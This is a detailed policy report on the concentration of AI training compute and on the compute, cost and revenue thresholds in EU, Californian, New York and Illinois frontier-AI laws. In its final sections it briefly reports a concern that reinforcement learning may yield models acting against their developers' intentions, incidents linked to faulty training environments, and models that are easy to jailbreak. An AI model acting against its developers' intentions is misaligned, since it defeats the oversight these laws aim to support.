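*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. 10% had access to H100s, then the newest chips, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out any model too large for a single server. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough.

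*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same typical figure, a median of four GPUs per paper, in a much larger sample of 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about a sixth of the papers gave a number. Among authors whose own accounts could be compared with their papers, 46% reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. The true median may therefore be higher, though probably still far below the thousands of chips in a large training run.

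Four GPUs can train larger models than many academics assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on newer chips with different combinations of memory-saving methods, and calculated that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, compared with 41 days at default settings. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 77 days on eight A100s or 32 days on eight H100s. A server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the time.

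A few universities have bought far more. Stanford HAI reports that Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and that in 2024 Princeton announced a purchase of 300 and the University of Texas at Austin announced one of 600. Meta announced in the same week as Princeton that it would buy 350,000. The University of Texas would need to run all 600 of its chips nonstop for nearly six years to supply the 31 million chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

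### Which companies and countries have the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s.

A company can train a frontier model on rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's central estimates are that they used the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100s, respectively, at the end of 2025. They have enough money, or enough credibility with investors, to sign very large contracts. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

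Computing power is divided even more unevenly between countries. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies own an estimated share of just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing that they rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France, which have long had strong public supercomputers, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025.

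China produces far more notable models than its share of the chips would suggest. Stanford HAI credits it with 30 of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 for the United States and two for Europe. A country with about a tenth of the hardware can therefore support many serious developers. But American models generally use more training compute, so the count isn't evidence that China has caught up at the frontier.

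### What three budgets buy

The table below is based on the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, 35% utilisation, and spending the whole budget on one pre-training run.

| Budget | H100-hours | Operations | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 36,500 | 4.5 × 10²² | 17 | A seventh of GPT-3 |
| $10 million | 3.65 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | Somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 |
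| $1 billion | 365 million | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 170,000 | Slightly less than Grok 4 |

A team that also has to pay for experiments could afford a final run less than half as large. But an efficient developer gets more computation for its money. Epoch AI's estimate of the chip-hours for Grok 4 implies about two-thirds more useful work per chip-hour than the table assumes.

A university group with a good grant, or a small start-up, can afford to spend $100,000 on training. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that would pay for training a model with about 20 billion parameters on 390 billion tokens, which is so little data that the model would be weak by current standards.

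A $10 million training run is too expensive for almost any university department. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports survey figures for 57 American computing departments that award doctorates. In the latest year, a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all its research, so the run would take more than a fifth of its annual spending. Spending at the 90th percentile had risen from $28.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile had barely changed. A well-funded start-up, a large charitable institute or a national research programme could pay for such a run.

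Only governments, the largest technology companies, and the few AI developers that investors back on a similar scale can spend $1 billion on a training run. One run isn't enough to keep a company at the frontier. If a leading run costs $500 million and research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, a company needs $2 billion to $5 billion for research compute, plus money for staff and for serving customers.

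### Cheaper ways to get a capable model

Most researchers avoid these costs by starting from a model someone else trained. Hao and colleagues found that only 13% of the papers in their sample focused on pre-training, and that the papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, study it or train it further.

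Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses little data. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 340 H100-hours, which cost a little over $900 at October's price. A budget of $100,000 would pay for about a hundred such runs, enough for a serious research programme on how models behave. The team still couldn't study how pre-training choices affect a large model, because it couldn't afford to repeat the original run with different data or a different design.

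A follower can also train on text that a stronger model has written. If a company charges $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $10,000. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that an open 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, and R1 itself scored 79.8%. However, someone must first pay to train the stronger model, and several leading developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

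Followers may also save on experiments by copying published methods, although MiniMax's spending fits that explanation and Z.ai's doesn't.

Good data can also make up for some of the difference in size. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. The gap was wide on the test it charts, a 2025 school mathematics competition, where Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo missed three times as many questions. That is still a remarkable result for a non-profit. Unlike most developers, the institute also publishes its data and training code, so other researchers can examine how it achieved this.

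These savings make it much easier to reach last year's frontier than the current one. If chips and methods keep improving at their estimated rates, a capability that takes a $500 million training run today would take a run costing $60 million to $121 million in a year. With the other computing needed to develop the model, the total would be about $130 million to $270 million. MiniMax already spends $141 million a year on research computing, which is at the lower end of that range. A team with $10 million for the final training run could match today's frontier in about two to three years, and one with $100,000 could do so in four to six, though a forecast that long is speculative.

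A two-year delay matters little to a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes, but much more to a company selling a general-purpose assistant, because its customers can switch to a better one. A researcher studying the risks of new models may not get a cheap copy until millions of people are already using the original.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by paying for shared computers. The compute used in one frontier training run is a useful measure of their size, though most of these programmes aim to serve many small projects.

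The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing that government agencies and companies provide. According to Allen and Taufer, its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The award is for operations, but even if all of it were spent on renting chips, it would buy only 12.8 million H100-hours. In 2023 the task force that designed the programme had proposed $2.6 billion over six years.

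Such programmes also tend to favour institutions that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of earlier national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying for time takes staff and experience, which smaller universities often lack.

Europe has much larger public machines. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Its budget of about €500 million covers the purchase and several years of operation. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a plan to give Swiss universities access to 10,000 chips of the same generation. Researchers used that Swiss system to train Apertus, an open model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule puts its training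 compute at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B and nearly twice that of DeepSeek-V3.

California's public cluster, CalCompute, doesn't exist yet. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets up a 14-member consortium to design it and requires a report by 1 January 2027 that estimates its cost and suggests who might pay. The law doesn't specify a budget, and planning starts only if the legislature funds it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes the cluster's purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing.

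| Programme | Disclosed resources | Llama 3.1 405B (31 million H100-hours) | Grok 4 (about 240 million H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | Would rent 41% of the hours | Would rent 5% of the hours |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 chips | 54 days | 14 months |
| Swiss universities' system | About 10,000 chips | 4 months | 2.8 years |
| CalCompute | None yet | | |

These times are for one project using the entire machine, which operators of public supercomputers are unlikely to allow for long. JUPITER could instead provide 6,000 research teams with four GPUs each. A government would therefore give the machine to one project if it wanted an independent frontier model, but divide it among many teams if it wanted a healthy research community.

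Europe will need bigger sites for the first purpose. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about 100 days. By the time such a site opens, the leading runs will probably be several times larger. Existing budgets can cover much of what the second purpose requires. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpreting models, testing their safety, and building models for rare languages or neglected diseases.

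### Does concentration do harm?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that company dominance reduces outside scrutiny, because outsiders can't test a model properly without access to it and companies share less than universities do. From a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, they estimated that all-academic teams published their code 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for all-company teams. The sample is small, but current practice at the frontier is even more closed. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

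Independence matters as well as access. A company's researchers may hesitate to publish work that damages its products or reveals its methods. Besiroglu and colleagues cite reports that Google dismissed a researcher over a paper on the risks of large language models. They also acknowledge that companies have good reasons to look for faults in their models and, unlike universities, can observe how millions of people use them.

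Critics don't need to be able to train a frontier model. Besiroglu and colleagues propose controlled access for outside researchers and independent audits, which both cost far less than a training run. An auditor with full access to one closed model could probably learn more about its dangers than a university could by spending $10 million on a weaker model of its own. Public computing would still help, because outside researchers need chips for large experiments and shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the company they are studying.

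The effect on competition is harder to judge. Several cloud companies supply their own rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing Gemini, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, rents computing to both Anthropic and Google. Such a supplier could raise a rival's costs or serve it last during a shortage. So far, though, the leading developers compete hard. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a price war with Anthropic helped push down the price of tokens in 2026. Lower prices benefit customers today but make it harder for a newcomer to earn back the cost of a large run.

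Concentration could also make oversight easier. A regulator can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than five hundred, and large clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power. Chip supply is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A government that can influence a few suppliers can therefore restrict who trains the largest models without watching every developer. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates show that some chips get past such controls, but developers who rely on smuggled chips pay more and get fewer.

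This advantage depends on dangerous capabilities remaining expensive. If the cost of matching a given model falls four- to eightfold a year, a regulator that watches only the five largest developers has a few years before much smaller organisations can train an equally capable one. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Open-weight releases can eliminate the delay, because anyone who downloads the model doesn't have to train it.

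The arguments about scrutiny and oversight are partly compatible. Inspection is practical when there are few developers, but inspectors and independent researchers still need a right to see the models. Without that right, concentration mainly makes it easier for a few companies to decide what everyone else can know about their systems.

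## Laws that apply above a line of compute or cost

Legislators who want to regulate only a few very large developers need a definition that separates them from everyone else. Most recent laws use training compute. A developer can calculate it in advance, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model. An inspector can later check the total against the developer's records. Small developers can also be sure the rules don't apply to them, because they couldn't afford a run that large. A European Commission spokesperson called the compute criterion fairly straightforward and easy for companies to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

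California's legislature wrote similar aims into SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to the text in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two counts but worse on the third, because outside estimates of a closed model's compute can be wrong by a factor of four or more.

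| Law | Compute line (operations) | Other condition | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Commission can also designate models below the line | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
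| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

In December 2026, developers therefore have to comply only with the European and Californian rules, but those in New York begin within weeks.

### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add a compute threshold to help developers decide whether a model qualifies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that threshold as typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the 6ND rule, a model of that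 size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. GPT-3, from 2020, used three times the threshold amount of compute. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's earlier working paper had suggested 10²², which would have covered much smaller projects.

Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The EU's AI Office can ask to see the documentation, which covers the computing resources used in training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

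The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore carries systemic risk. Its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Releasing the model as open source doesn't remove these duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

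The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that the model will cross it. According to Recital 112 of the Act, developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the line. A forecast can therefore create a legal duty while the model is still unfinished. A developer that plans for 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then does a fifth more reinforcement learning than planned could cross the line late in training, so it needs to keep a running total.

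In its notification, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the line, so a developer that suspends its safety work while waiting for an answer risks having breached them.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 5,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune the model on a billion tokens. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new data.

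Many companies don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. For models with systemic risk, the guidelines then use the legal threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, so the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that knew this could use 50 times as much compute before becoming a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its own customers with a stricter limit.

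### Three states with the same threshold

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws. All three define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, so it can't wait for the final total to check whether the law applies.

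Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

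Most of the expensive duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from using their models internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but this penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even for the duties they share.

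New York first passed a law with different definitions, then replaced it in early 2026 with a version close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and each repeat violation can cost a large developer $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

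Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies an annual independent audit as the main addition to the other states' requirements. The audits begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), auditors must have access to unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes under the law, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

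None of the three states requires a developer to publish the number of operations used to train a model. New York's disclosure statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and California's release report covers uses and languages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for a public list of registered large developers, but an outsider won't be able to tell from it which of a company's models are above 10²⁶ operations, or whether an unregistered company should be listed.

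### What counts towards the total

The three states use almost identical counting rules. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that stops pre-training at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. The rules don't mention small experiments or separate failed runs.

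The state laws don't mention synthetic data, but Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists generating it, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities that improve a model before release. Counting it often makes little difference. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs 8 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens, which is 8% of the EU's upper threshold and less than 1% of the states'.

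The compute used to train the model that generated the data matters far more. In the earlier example, a developer used a private model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations to generate training data for a released one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The developer still counts as a frontier developer because it trained the larger model. If its revenue is high enough, it must also report on the risks of using that model internally. But the states' counting rules don't clearly require it to add the two models' training compute together, so it could argue that the smaller model needs no release report.

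The state laws also lack an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for modifications. If a start-up slightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the result is a frontier model because the original run's compute counts toward the total. But the start-up is probably exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute the developer has used or intends to use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

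The states leave other technical choices to the developer. If software repeats the forward pass to save memory, a run that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations under the 6ND rule takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the chips. The definitions don't specify which figure to use, and this developer would be below the threshold under the 6ND rule but above it by the chips' total. Some developers count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which is harder to reconcile with a law that counts individual "integer or floating-point operations". The number format doesn't affect the legal total.

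### What it costs to reach each line

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour with 16-bit arithmetic. The table applies the earlier pricing formula to each threshold, first at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, then at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour and 35% utilisation.

| Line | H100-hours at 40% | Cost at $2.00 and 40% | Cost at $2.74 and 35% |
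|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 70,000 | $140,000 | $220,000 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (EU, modification when the original compute is unknown) | 2.3 million | $4.7 million | $7.3 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 7 million | $14 million | $22 million |
| 10²⁶ (California, New York, Illinois) | 70 million | $140 million | $220 million |

A university group could therefore reach the lowest line, and a well-funded start-up the EU's upper one.

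Both estimates for 10²⁶ operations are below the $260 million that Denain and Wu's assumptions give. All these figures exclude salaries and experiments. With the earlier multiplier of 2.2 to cover other computing, developing a model at the EU's upper line would cost about $31 million at the lower price, before salaries.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 1% of the cost of a training run that just reaches the state's threshold, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company willing to break the law. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

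### Tests set in dollars

Several American bills set thresholds based on the cost of training, either alone or together with the number of operations. The best known is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training started. Its requirements, described in a California State Assembly analysis, were much heavier than SB 53's and included safety protocols before training and the ability to shut a model down. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, also set a $100 million threshold.

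New York's original bill used the same two tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as what the final training run would cost at average published US cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* called this definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

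An earlier version from the New York State Senate counted all "compute used in training a model", not just the compute used in the final run. If that included experiments and failed attempts, and the total cost was 2.2 times that of the final run, a developer could have reached $100 million with a final run of about $45 million. The earlier version also required a developer to file a safety plan before training if its planned spending would take it over the line. Legislators dropped that requirement, so a cost forecast no longer triggered any duty by itself.

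The New York bill had a separate $5 million line for models made by distillation from a larger one. A model that crossed this line counted as a frontier model, but the bill's full set of duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) objects that a start-up with $30 million in capital could cross the line and face the full set of duties, but such a start-up wouldn't have qualified as a large developer. The final law has no rule on distillation.

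#### Changing prices

The same training run can fall below a dollar threshold one month and above it another, because the price of compute changes. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined a developer by computing power that "costs at least $100,000,000" at prevailing cloud prices, with no operation count. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation takes about 42 million H100-hours. It would have cost $72 million at the one-year contract price of October 2025 and $115 million at the rental index of October 2026, so only the later price would bring its developer under the bill.

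Over longer periods, the price per operation has usually fallen, which weakens a legal threshold set in dollars. If chips deliver 1.38 times as many operations per dollar each year, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations now and 3.6 × 10²⁶ in five years, so a model's training compute could grow fivefold without crossing the threshold. A threshold set in operations would become stricter, because the cost of reaching 10²⁶ would fall from $140 million to $28 million over the same period and the law would cover smaller companies.

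SB 1047 and the original New York bill required a model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs more than $100 million, so whether a model qualified would depend on its operation count. If the price fell below $1.42 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and qualification would depend on cost instead. At the 1.38-fold annual rate of improvement, the price would fall that far in about a year.

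#### Different accounts

Developers also pay very different amounts for the same computation. Using market prices for everyone, as New York's original bill did, stops an owner of cheap chips from claiming a lower cost than a company that rents. But the result still depends on which market price is used. 70 million H100-hours cost $119 million at the October 2025 contract price and $248 million at the median advertised price of October 2026. The word "published" in New York's definition suggests advertised prices, but it doesn't settle which chip to price or whether to use on-demand or three-year commitment rates.

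An operation count avoids these disputes. Its own ambiguities, such as whether to count repeated work, are narrower and easier for a regulator to settle with a technical rule. Unlike the count, cost reflects the extra chip time that reinforcement learning needs for each operation. That is useful for measuring a developer's resources, but the time chips spend waiting on memory doesn't make a model more dangerous.

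#### Revenue instead of compute cost

New York amended its law to replace the test of compute spending with a test of annual revenue above $500 million, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Revenue appears in ordinary company accounts, so a regulator doesn't need to estimate chip prices. The revenue test also protects small companies if falling prices let them reach 10²⁶ operations.

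But revenue is a poor measure of a young company's resources. A start-up could raise $2 billion, spend $500 million on a training run and have nothing to sell yet. In all three states it would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, and in Illinois it wouldn't need an audit. The test is also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in January could avoid the heavier duties until the following January.

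California's lawmakers can revisit these choices, but not quickly. Amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

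### Federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American law, using it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. Illinois uses the same figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule issued that month would have restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply.

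In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers take part voluntarily, so the order doesn't replace the states' mandatory thresholds. Congress had not enacted a threshold of its own by early December 2026.

A federal definition could eventually change the state ones. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of the state law. All three states also allow developers to meet incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least equivalent. In Illinois, that standard must also include independent audits.

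## How well training compute picks out the models that matter

Legislators who set compute thresholds assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Experiments support the link between compute and capability when everything else stays the same. Du et al. (2024) kept the data, tokenization and network design fixed, and found that models with equal pre-training loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, which is a reason to expect new abilities, and perhaps new dangers, from larger runs.

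But developers differ in their data and methods, and they now make many of their gains after pre-training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were relying on pre-training scale in their laws just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

The link between capability and danger is looser. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A weaker model that complies may help a criminal more than a stronger one that refuses. Training compute can only indicate what a model might be able to do, so regulators have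 to learn about its safeguards in some other way.

### What the count of operations misses

A 2025 article by Epoch AI, with contributors from Google DeepMind, raises three objections to compute thresholds. One is that the usual method adds up pre-training and post-training operations as if they were equally valuable. The article compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

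According to the article, the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute to continue pre-training. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues supports this. On that scale, 10% more compute adds 0.168 × ln 1.1, or about 0.016 units, while the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't confirmed which base model it used for o1, and because "high" refers to a setting at which the model thinks for longer, so some of the gain came from inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example because its base model is known. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The article puts the compute for those steps at a fifth of pre-training, much more than the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues report. Even with the larger figure, the total comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,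 well below every threshold for the most powerful models, so the extra training didn't change the model's legal status.

This objection may weaken as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. According to the article, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and a developer that keeps increasing it will eventually push its total compute over the threshold. Total compute would still rank models poorly, since a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them in reinforcement learning, could well be stronger than one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ in pre-training alone.

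The article's next objection is that some compute goes uncounted, such as the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

Counting the teacher's training compute also raises problems. If one teacher model helps train twenty small ones, adding its full compute to each could put all twenty over the threshold, including a weak model made for phones. Dividing the teacher's compute among them would make each model's legal status depend on how many others the developer trained.

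Leaving out synthetic data usually matters less. Generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which the article describes as an extreme case. Adding a quarter to a model's total changes its legal status only if the total was already at least 80% of the threshold. Developers also use compute to create practice tasks and to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Few counting rules cover these uses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, had models write entire training environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rules.

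The third objection is that a model can become more capable after training ends. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Claude models program far better in Claude Code, which connects them to other software. A customer can add such tools months after the developer has calculated the model's training compute for legal purposes.

According to the article, legislators could account for better pre-training methods by updating the threshold from time to time. But nobody can yet write a reliable formula that weights the different uses of compute, because researchers don't know how much each use adds to capability or how the uses affect one another.

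Epoch AI nevertheless defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Besides the practical advantages that attracted legislators, it notes that compute totals are comparable across companies, and it expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. The filter only has to select models for closer examination. Selecting a harmless model wastes some of the regulator's time, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be examined.

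On that test, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations now looks too high. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its 2026 frontier models took less, so a regulator that examined only models above the threshold would miss some of the strongest in the world. The threshold probably still works for identifying developers, because a company that advances the frontier with smaller runs is likely to have at least one run above 10²⁶ as well, as Nesov suspects Anthropic does.

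### Loss as an alternative to compute

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds better data or methods, even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

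Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, according to Faisal.

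This doesn't contradict Du et al., who compared models trained on the same data. OpenAI's models differ mainly in what happened after pre-training.

A regulator watching only loss would have seen very little of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's own capabilities index rose nearly twice as fast in the second half of a recent four-year period as in the first. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important.

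Kaplan also warns that developers could cheat by changing how they train to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Hiding computing operations is harder, because an inspector can compare the reported total with chip-hours and electricity bills.

A limit on loss alone could also make development less safe by encouraging reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网 reports. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica notes. Compute thresholds encourage reinforcement learning less, because its compute counts toward the legal total.

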